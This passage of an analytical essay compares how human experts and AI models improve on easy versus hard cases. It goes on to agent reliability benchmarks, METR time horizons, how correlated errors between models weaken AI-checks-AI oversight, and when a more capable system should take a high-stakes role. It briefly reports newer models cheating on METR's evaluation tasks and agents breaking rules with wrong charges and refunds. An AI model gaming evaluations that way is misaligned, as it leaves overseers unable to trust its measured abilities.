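Speed shows a similar pattern. In *Prostate MRI learning curves*, trainees' reading times fell most in the first 50 of 200 cases.

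Years on the job are a poor substitute for practice with feedback. Among the doctors in the skin study, starting scores did not correlate with years of experience in diagnosing skin lesions. Specialists are more accurate than students but still make mistakes. *EYE-ECG* cites a meta-analysis of 78 studies in which medical students read 42% of heart tracings correctly and cardiologists 75%.

An overall learning curve that flattens early mostly reflects the common cases. According to *Interpretation difficulty of normal versus abnormal radiographs using a pediatric example* (Boutis, Cano and colleagues, 2016), the ankle collection imitated the mix of cases in a children's emergency department. It had 76 growth-plate fractures but only one case of osteochondritis dissecans, in which a piece of bone and cartilage comes loose. In a random order, that case has only a 21% chance of appearing among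 the first 50, so a trainee could reach the flat part of the curve without seeing the condition.

The remaining errors in the skin study were uneven. The most common melanoma in the practice set, superficial spreading melanoma, came up 5,071 times, and the doctors called it benign 30% of the time. Nodular melanoma came up 306 times, and they called it benign 42% of the time. In about half of those mistakes they took it for a haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, so part of the problem was that the two can look alike. Rarity in the practice set didn't always make a large difference. The doctors recognised Spitz naevi, an uncommon type of mole, as moles 45% of the time, compared with 49% for compound naevi, which came up almost 30 times as often.

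### Easy and hard cases

Comparing rates of improvement requires splitting accuracy by difficulty at several levels of experience. Boutis and colleagues did this with the ankle X-rays and 130 people, from medical students to senior doctors. Abnormal X-rays were harder on average than normal ones. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy scores.

| Experience | Errors, normal X-rays | Errors, abnormal X-rays | Gap | Error ratio |
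|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 55% | 20 points | 1.6 |
| Residents and fellows | 26% | 45% | 19 points | 1.7 |
| Staff physicians | 13% | 32% | 19 points | 2.5 |

The odds of a correct answer were 3.6 times as high for staff physicians as for students on normal X-rays, and 2.6 times as high on abnormal ones. Experience therefore helped less with the abnormal X-rays, which were harder, whether measured by the ratio or the odds, and the gap between normal and abnormal X-rays hardly changed.

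However, the study included only eight staff physicians, and it compared them with a separate group of students instead of following the same people over the years. The test also set a higher bar for abnormal X-rays, because participants had to mark the right place as well as say that something was wrong. Abnormal X-rays weren't rare, at 38% of the collection. Some normal X-rays were among the hardest, especially those of younger children and of children with an extra centre of bone growth.

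An older experiment on skin disease gave a more favourable result. Norman, Rosenthal and colleagues showed people at five levels of training 100 slides of 20 common skin disorders, with two typical and three atypical slides for each disorder. Average accuracy rose from 21% for medical students to 87% for dermatologists.

Typical slides made up a constant share of the errors at all the higher levels of expertise, so the ratio of atypical to typical errors stayed constant too. If expertise meant giving the right weight to each separate feature, that share should have shrunk as expertise grew, because people would master typical cases first and atypical ones, which have fewer of those features, much later.

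A constant ratio of atypical to typical errors means that the log-odds of a right answer improved more on atypical slides. Suppose the 40 typical slides out of 100 always account for a quarter of the errors. When overall accuracy rises from 50% to 87%, the error rate falls from 31% to 8% on typical slides and from 63% to 16% on atypical ones. The odds of a right answer rise about fivefold on typical slides and almost ninefold on atypical ones.

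Dermatologists also kept making mistakes on slides that residents found fairly easy. Norman and colleagues think experts mostly recognise a case by its resemblance to earlier ones, and make mistakes when it resembles one with a different diagnosis. The study had only six people at each level, so the dermatologists made only about 78 errors in total, which is a small number to divide into groups.

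Studies of two other medical skills found different patterns. In *Learning curve in intestinal ultrasound*, trainees started lower on advanced measurements than on basic ones but improved about two and a half times as fast, although no single measurement improved significantly. In an online course on reading ECGs, practice raised the log-odds of a correct answer more than twice as fast for normal ECGs as for pericarditis or ischaemia, and hardly at all for an enlarged heart muscle or one major type of heart attack. Normal ECGs were by far the most common, but frequency alone can't explain these differences, since pericarditis was the least common diagnosis and accuracy on it still improved more than on the last two.

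Trainers can also change the mix of cases that learners see, much as AI developers repeat rare examples. *Mastering Electrocardiogram Interpretation Skills Through a Perceptual and Adaptive Learning Module* (Krasne, Stevens and colleagues) describes software that shows a diagnosis more often when the learner is slow or wrong, and drops it after three quick right answers in a row. Before training, third-year emergency residents gave the right answer within 15 seconds at least 80% of the time for only one of 15 diagnoses. After an average of 46 minutes of training, they did so for seven.

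The residents had presumably seen many tracings at work, where common diagnoses dominate, so 46 minutes of balanced practice achieved a lot. But Krasne and colleagues didn't compare the software with ordinary practice of the same length, so the gain may have come more from the feedback than from the choice of cases. One of the researchers also holds patents on the method and founded a company that develops it.

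### When experience misleads

Experience can make people worse at misleading cases. AuntMinnieEurope's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* describes an experiment in which hospital residents diagnosed some cases and then new ones, some of which resembled the earlier cases but had a different diagnosis. The scores are out of 4.

| Residents | Cases resembling earlier ones | Other new cases |
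|---|---|---|
| First-year | 2.03 | 1.42 |
| Second-year | 1.55 | 2.19 |

Second-year residents did better than first-years on the other cases but worse on the misleading ones, where they tended to repeat the earlier diagnosis. Their average across both kinds of case was slightly higher, so an overall score would have hidden their worse results on the misleading cases.

The two groups differ by only one year of training, so this doesn't show that senior doctors do even worse. Research on chess suggests the opposite. Bilalić and colleagues (2008) gave players problems with a familiar solution and a better, less familiar one. Even experts fixed on the familiar solution and missed the better one, but stronger players did so less often. People, like some models, may get worse at misleading cases before they get better, but chess problems and diagnoses are too different to combine these results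 into one learning curve.

### Missing things because they are rare

People can also miss a rare target that they would easily recognise if it came up more often. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and later studies found the same in radiologists. Boutis and colleagues cite an experiment in which lung nodules were harder to find when the X-rays showing them were mixed with many normal ones. They also cite a trial in which trainees who practised on a higher proportion of normal X-rays missed more fractures. The best training mix had 50% to 70% abnormal X-rays, a far higher share than most doctors see at work.

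Carelessness isn't the only possible reason. Suppose every image looks somewhat suspicious, the level of suspicion follows a bell curve, and the average is three standard deviations higher for images that contain a target. A reader who wants to make the fewest mistakes has to choose a cut-off above which to report a target.

| Share of images with a target | Targets missed | False alarms on other images | All mistakes |
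|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| 1% | 51% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

When targets are rare, the best cut-off for reporting a target rises, so a reader with the same eyesight and knowledge misses about half of them. To keep missing only 7%, the reader would have to treat a missed target as 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

A classifier trained to make as few errors as possible is subject to the same trade-off, so if 1% of its training images show a tumour, it will also learn to require strong evidence before reporting one. But a radiologist's expectations shift during the working day, while a classifier that judges each scan separately gives the same answer whether or not the last thousand scans were normal. Developers can also change a classifier's cut-off directly, which is much easier than persuading a tired person to expect a very rare finding.

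### Do experts notice that a case is unusual?

Errors on unusual cases would do less harm if experts noticed that something didn't fit and slowed down or asked for help, but the evidence that they do this is fairly weak.

In the best-known test, Meyer and colleagues (2013) gave 118 American general internists two easier and two harder written cases. The physicians diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly but only 5.8% of the harder ones. Their average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 10, fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. If 6.4 means roughly a 64% chance of being right, they were overconfident by about 17 points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones.

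The internists asked for reference materials more often on the harder cases, so they at least partly recognized the difficulty. But they generally didn't ask for more tests or consultations, according to *Bold and Wrong*, an article from the medical insurer CRICO, and the more confident a physician was, the fewer tests they requested. With only two hard cases, the 5.8% figure is weak evidence of how often internists fail in general. The evidence for a mismatch between confidence and accuracy is stronger, because it appeared on average across 118 people.

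The ankle X-rays produced the same mismatch. Participants were right on 76% of the normal X-rays and 52% of the abnormal ones, yet they chose "definitely" over "probably" about equally often for both (30% and 34%) and spent about the same time on each (27 and 28 seconds). Most participants were students, so this is weaker evidence about experts.

Response times in the skin experiment are more encouraging. People at every level took longer over the slides they got wrong, and the difference grew sharply with expertise. Dermatologists apparently slowed down when a slide puzzled them. Slowing down didn't prevent those errors, but a colleague or a computer could treat a long hesitation as a warning, even when the doctor sounds sure.

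Deliberately slowing down can help. When second-year residents went back over the misleading cases and reasoned through them step by step, their score rose from 1.55 to 2.03, closing three-quarters of the gap with their score on the other cases. A second look might have helped even without the structured reasoning. The residents also reviewed these cases on instruction, whereas a doctor at work would first have to suspect that a case was misleading.

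Skill probably improves self-awareness somewhat. *Self-Monitoring Accuracy over Time for a Complex Diagnostic Skill* (2026) summarises research finding that people who performed better also judged their own performance more accurately. The same research suggests asking how confident one is about the case at hand rather than about one's general ability. But a person can be good at judging familiar cases and still fail to recognise an unfamiliar one.

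### People and models compared

People don't clearly close the gap between hard and easy cases faster than models do. As models grew, the ratio of their error rate on hard cases to their error rate on easy ones usually rose, while the odds of a right answer often improved about as much on hard cases as on easy ones. Among people, the error ratio rose for ankle X-rays, stayed level for skin disease and probably fell for intestinal ultrasound. The human studies compare people with different amounts of training, while most of the AI studies compare models of different sizes, so even identical curves wouldn't mean that people and models improve through the same process.

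People seem to need far fewer examples than language models to learn some things. Students reached 75% after 34 heart tracings, or two or three examples of each rhythm, whereas BLOOM got only a quarter of trivia questions right with about ten relevant documents for each. But this comparison overstates the students' advantage, because they had already had hours of lectures and heart rhythms follow rules that can be applied to new tracings, unlike a fact such as Dante's birthplace. Where the task was closer to pure recognition, as with skin lesions, 500 examples raised doctors' accuracy by only about ten points. A fair test would teach a person and a model the same unfamiliar category from the same examples.

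Lessons spread more easily among AI systems than among human experts. Waymo could send its school-bus correction to every affected car. A doctor who learns from an unusual case has to teach colleagues about it, and most other doctors will never hear of it.

Neither people nor models reliably detect their own errors. The internists were overconfident on hard cases, much like the image classifiers in *Beyond Confidence*. Developers can train a language model to decline to answer more often, as the smaller GPT-5 models do on obscure facts, but it may still be confidently wrong about a misleading case, where no gap in its knowledge signals a likely error.

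People and models often make mistakes on different cases, as they did on mARC-QA and the Dutch word puzzles. Those tests gave both the same questions but measured each only once. The learning curves for X-rays, heart tracings and skin lesions cover only people, so they can't show whether a model's errors become more or less like an expert's as both improve.

A second opinion is worth more when the two sets of errors overlap less. Suppose a doctor and a model are each right on 80% of cases. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 4% of cases. If their errors have a correlation of about 0.45, as those of two language models did in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, both will be wrong on 11%. Even when only one is wrong, someone still has to work out which one.

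## Trusting a more capable system in a high-stakes role

People who delegate a task to an AI system usually see only one attempt. If the system might fail tomorrow at something it did correctly today, its average score is a poor guide to any particular attempt. Most published scores for AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, come from a single run, so they don't show whether an agent succeeds consistently at the same task.

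### The same task, five times

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files, and τ-bench simulates airline customer service. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks because the rest contained errors. Each agent tried every task five times, and the researchers also tested the agents with reworded instructions, faulty tools and data in a different format.

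The twelve measures cover consistency (whether an agent behaves the same way each time), robustness (whether small changes lower its accuracy), predictability (whether its confidence matches its results), and safety (how often and how badly it breaks rules). Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, much less than accuracy did. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA.

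This conclusion depends partly on how the overall score is calculated. The score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and leaves out safety because an average could hide rare but severe failures. Getting the same outcome each time counts for only a ninth of the score, the same as using a similar amount of time and money each time. Another two-ninths comes from robustness to faulty tools and changed formats, where most models were already close to the maximum.

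The measure of outcome consistency can also fall as a model gets better. If an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its runs at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. If an agent goes from never solving a hard task to solving it 80% of the time, its score drops from 1 to 0.36, so it can look less reliable than one that can't solve the task at all.

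Rabanser and colleagues deliberately separated consistency from accuracy. They argue that an agent that always fails on the same tasks is easier to manage than one that fails unpredictably. This is true if someone knows which tasks it fails on. But unpredictable failures have an advantage, since running the task again may fix them if the agent hasn't already acted on its error, for example by paying out the wrong refund.

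The settings may also have favoured older models. The researchers turned off random sampling where they could, but many of the newer models were reasoning models, which don't offer that option. The predictability score, however, favours newer models because it rises with accuracy. A model that always states its true average success rate as its confidence scores 0.76 if it is right 60% of the time and 0.91 if it is right 90%, although in neither case does its confidence help identify which answers are wrong.

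The separate measures are therefore more informative than the overall score. Agents that could solve a task often didn't solve it on every attempt, and rewording a request still lowered many models' accuracy. The newest models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, where wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. Some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder tasks and others were less consistent, so difficulty alone doesn't explain unpredictable failure.

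### Task lengths at 50% and 80% success

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it should complete half the time. Length is how long the task would take a skilled person. The 80% horizon is the length at which the model should succeed four times out of five. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results.

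A 50% chance of success at a given task length is an average across tasks, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both horizons from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026. The ratios are calculated from those figures.

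| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

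The two horizons seem to grow at about the same rate. They were about 3.5 minutes and 37 seconds for GPT-4, released in March 2023, so both had grown roughly 300-fold by the time of Mythos Preview. METR also describes the two trends as very similar.

Equal growth has a useful interpretation in log-odds. METR fits a curve of the form

log-odds of success = b × ln(T₅₀/T),

where T is the length of the task, T₅₀ is the model's 50% horizon and b determines how steeply success falls with length. An 80% chance of success means log-odds of 1.39, so the ratio of the two horizons is e^(1.39/b). If that ratio stays the same from one model to the next, so does b, and the newer model gains the same log-odds on long tasks as on short ones. By this measure, models have no special weakness on longer tasks.

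The individual figures are too uncertain to rule out a moderate difference. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 61 hours for the 50% horizon and from 27 to 170 minutes for the 80% horizon. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable. When METR (2026) enlarged the test in January, only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest had only estimates.

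A tenfold increase in task length also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes, so a jump from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A model's 80% horizon may therefore grow quickly for a while because difficulty is hardly increasing over that range. The overall growth rate is more robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, although the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of two.

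The 50% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that pace, a model that succeeds 80% of the time at a given length arrives about 11 months after one that succeeds half the time. High-stakes work usually needs better than 80%. Extending the curve for Mythos Preview to 99% gives a horizon of only about three and a half minutes, roughly the same as GPT-4's 50% horizon. This figure is only a rough guide. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would need many more short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

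Cheating makes newer models harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) estimated a 50% time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol of about 11 hours when it counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these estimates robust.

METR's tasks also provide little evidence about work that a program can't check. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and models were weaker at those requiring judgment. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

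### When a better system does more harm

An employer might respond to better results by giving the system harder work. The older and newer models from the earlier example show how this can go wrong. Suppose an error on an easy case does 1 unit of harm and an error on a hard case does 100.

| Model and case mix | Harm from easy cases | Harm from hard cases | Expected harm per case |
|---|---|---|---|
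| Older model, 5% hard | 0.095 | 3.000 | 3.10 |
| Newer model, 5% hard | 0.011 | 0.715 | 0.73 |
| Newer model, 25% hard | 0.009 | 3.575 | 3.58 |

On the original work, the newer model cuts expected harm by about three-quarters. If the employer then gives it work in which a quarter of the cases are hard, harm per case is higher than it was with the older model. The two are equal when about 22% of the cases are hard.

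Hard cases account for 38% of the newer model's errors on the original work but 98% of the harm. Eliminating every easy error would therefore remove most of the errors but less than 2% of the harm.

The newer model isn't worse than the older one at the harder work, where the older one would cause harm of about 15 per case. Whether the change is a mistake depends on who handled the extra hard cases before, which a comparison of the two models can't show. If specialists got 10% of them wrong, giving them to a model that gets 14.3% wrong raises the harm per case by 4.3. If overworked staff got 30% wrong, the same change lowers it by 15.7.

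### Does confidence fall on the cases a model gets wrong?

One safeguard is to hand a case to a person whenever the system's confidence is low. For this to work, confidence has to be lower on errors than on right answers, a property researchers call discrimination. They often measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen error. Good calibration alone doesn't guarantee discrimination. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold would separate its errors from its right answers.

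Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after finishing each task. Calibration, which is how closely confidence matches the actual success rate, improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it was worse in some of the newest models. Both were modestly worse on GAIA's harder tasks. So recent models' confidence is a better guide to how often they are wrong than to which answers are wrong.

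A rule for handing cases over to a person can also catch most errors but prevent little harm. In 1,000 cases from the original work, the newer model makes about 11 easy errors and 7 hard ones. Suppose its confidence is low on 80% of the easy errors but only 20% of the hard ones, because the wrong answer looks obvious in many hard cases. Handing over every low-confidence case would then catch 57% of the errors but prevent only 21% of the harm, even if the person never made a mistake.

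People also make mistakes on such cases, as the internists did on the harder written cases. Before relying on this safeguard, an employer would need to measure how often the system hands over cases where it would otherwise make a serious error, and how often people then get those cases right.

### Different models, the same mistakes

A second AI model can check the first cheaply and without the fatigue that affects human reviewers, but it helps only if it makes different mistakes. More capable models seem to make more similar mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found this trend even after correcting for the agreement that higher accuracy produces. Errors were only slightly more alike on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend.

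*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern, with errors overlapping most among accurate models and those from the same developer. It mainly measures how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. The paper acknowledges that better models may tend to choose wrong answers that are closer to the right one. If so, some of the agreement reflects progress, but it still makes a second model less useful as a check.

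Later work suggests that choosing models from different developers helps only a little. Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the correlation between the errors of 15 models. On a mix of tests, it was 0.53 for models from the same family and 0.46 for models from different families. On a harder test, it was 0.40 and 0.38. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the errors of a checker from another family were no more independent than those of a checker from the same family. Replacing one judge with another helped most when their errors overlapped least, though the study compared only six set-ups.

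Suppose two models each get 14.3% of hard cases wrong. If their errors were independent, comparing their answers could reveal at most 86% of the first model's errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.46, the comparison could reveal at most 46%.

Adding more models may help less than these pairwise figures suggest. Chen gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%). The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on only 2.3%. But a faulty answer key would also make every model appear to fail, and about nine problems with faulty keys would explain the whole difference.

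Voting among models has a similar limit. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Weaker models may have pulled the vote down, so a vote among only the best ones could do better.

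Shared errors also make agreement look more convincing than it should. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested AI judges trained from the same base model with different random starting points. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding a second judge from the same base model helped only about a tenth as much as adding an independent one would.

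People's errors may overlap less than AI models' errors do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three AI models and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The human figures come from other research, so differences between the questions could explain part of the gap. Still, the gap is a reason to keep some human checks even where a second model is more accurate than a person.

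### Reviewing work that is nearly always right

Human reviewers, like people searching images for rare targets, may miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer.

The earlier calculation for image searches also applies to a person checking a model's answers. Suppose wrong answers look more suspicious than right ones by the same margin that separated images with targets from images without them, and the reviewer chooses the cut-off that gives the fewest mistakes.

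| Model | Errors in 1,000 cases | Share the reviewer misses | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 125 | 20% | 25 |
| Newer | 19 | 43% | 8 |

The newer model makes 85% fewer errors before review but only about 68% fewer after it. Replacing the older model is still an improvement, but the reviewer now catches a smaller share of the errors. An employer who assumed the reviewer would still miss only 20% of them would expect about four errors to remain instead of eight.

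Real reviewers could do better or worse than this. A reviewer who knows that some errors are very harmful should accept more false alarms to catch them. But a language model can supply a plausible explanation for a wrong answer, which an X-ray can't. In Zhou and colleagues' survey, people typically accepted 10% to 40% of wrong answers even though wrong answers were common. People can also answer a direct question wrongly, as the Waymo worker did in saying that a school bus had no active signals.

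Employers can test reviewers by planting known errors among the cases. In the same calculation, adding 50 to every 1,000 cases would reduce the share of errors missed from 43% to about 27%, because reviewers would have reason to expect more of them. It would also let the employer measure directly how many errors reviewers catch. But the planted errors have to resemble the serious ones. If they are all obvious, a high catch rate is weak evidence that reviewers would catch an error in a misleading case that looks routine.

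### Is doing less harm than people enough?

One view is that an AI system should be given a role if it would cause less total harm than the people who would otherwise do the work. The strongest argument for this is that waiting causes harm. If people cause 100 serious injuries a year in some job and a system would cause 20, each year of delay results in 80 more injuries. A regulator that demands proof of safety in every rare situation may be protecting a few people from the system's mistakes while leaving many more exposed to human ones.

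People also rarely have to meet such a demand. Doctors don't have to show a low error rate on each rare disease before seeing patients, and the evidence on human experts suggests that many couldn't. On this view, it shouldn't matter if a self-driving car makes a mistake no person would make, as long as it prevents enough ordinary crashes.

Supporters of trusting a more capable system in a high-stakes role should accept a comparison between the system and people on the same cases, with each error weighted by the harm it does. Waymo's injury-crash record is close to the evidence they need. A better average on test questions isn't enough, because the test may have a different mix of cases than the role does and may count all errors equally.

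The opposing view is that a system also needs separate evidence on rare, severe cases. In aviation, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration uses a target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, according to Rabanser and colleagues. By the 3/n rule, showing this through flying alone would take three billion hours without such a failure.

Engineers therefore need other evidence, such as an analysis of how each part can fail and with what consequences. For example, if two independent systems each fail once in 30,000 hours and either can keep the aircraft safe, both should fail in the same hour only about once in 900 million hours. This reasoning is much weaker for two AI models, whose failures may be correlated. If the correlation were 0.46, they would fail together about once in 65,000 hours. That figure comes from test questions, not aircraft, but it shows why a second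 model can't replace a backup that fails for different reasons.

Separate evidence on rare, hard cases is worth having even when a system's average performance is excellent. Thousands of copies of one model can make the same mistake at once, whereas most human errors happen one at a time. Total errors can also fall while errors rise for some people. Suppose doctors misdiagnose 5% of 950 typical patients and 10% of 50 atypical ones, while a model misdiagnoses 1% of the typical patients and 30% of the atypical ones. With the model, total errors fall from about 52 to 24, but errors on atypical patients triple from 5 to 15.

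Someone who holds this view should accept tests on each known kind of severe case, with the cases chosen before any model has answered them. The developer would also need to repeat the tests after updates and show that the system fails safely in situations it doesn't recognise. Testing can't cover severe cases that nobody has thought of, so limits on what the system can do matter as well. For example, if a customer-service agent can't issue large refunds, its error rate on them doesn't need to be tiny.

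### Matching the standard to the role

The two views disagree less than they seem to, because total harm includes rare disasters. Suppose a system causes a disaster once in a million cases, and each disaster does 1,000,000 units of harm. That adds 1 unit to the expected harm per case, which is more than the newer model's ordinary errors add on the original work. Yet a trial of 100,000 cases would have about a 90% chance of including no disaster, in which case the system would look much safer than it is.

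We can calculate when an average is good enough. Suppose people cause 3.10 units of harm per case, as the older model did, and the new system's ordinary errors cause 0.73, a reduction of 2.37. After 10,000 cases without a disaster, the rate of disasters could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. We can then rely on the reduction only if a disaster causes less than about 7,900 units of harm, as much as 79 hard errors. After a million such cases, that limit rises to about 790,000. This assumes that people cause no disasters either and that neither the system nor its work has changed.

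Comparing total harm therefore suits jobs with many similar cases, limited damage from any one mistake, and good records of human performance. Sorting routine insurance claims fits well if customers can appeal. City driving fits fairly well, because a crash usually harms only a few people and Waymo has driven hundreds of millions of miles. But Waymo's school-bus and power-cut failures are a reason to test rare scenes separately, especially those in which a whole fleet could fail together.

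There should be separate evidence that a system is reliable on rare cases before it takes on a job where one mistake could harm many people or can't be undone, such as controlling a power grid or setting drug doses automatically across a hospital chain. A long record of ordinary success is weak evidence that a system is fit for such a job, particularly if most of that record comes from easier work.

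The same model may also need to meet different standards in different roles. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks could be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without supervision. In medicine, a model that suggests diagnoses can help even if some are wrong, provided a doctor actually checks them. A system that decides on its own who can stay at home needs to be backed by evidence of how it handles emergencies that don't look typical, such as the asthma cases that ChatGPT Health underestimated.
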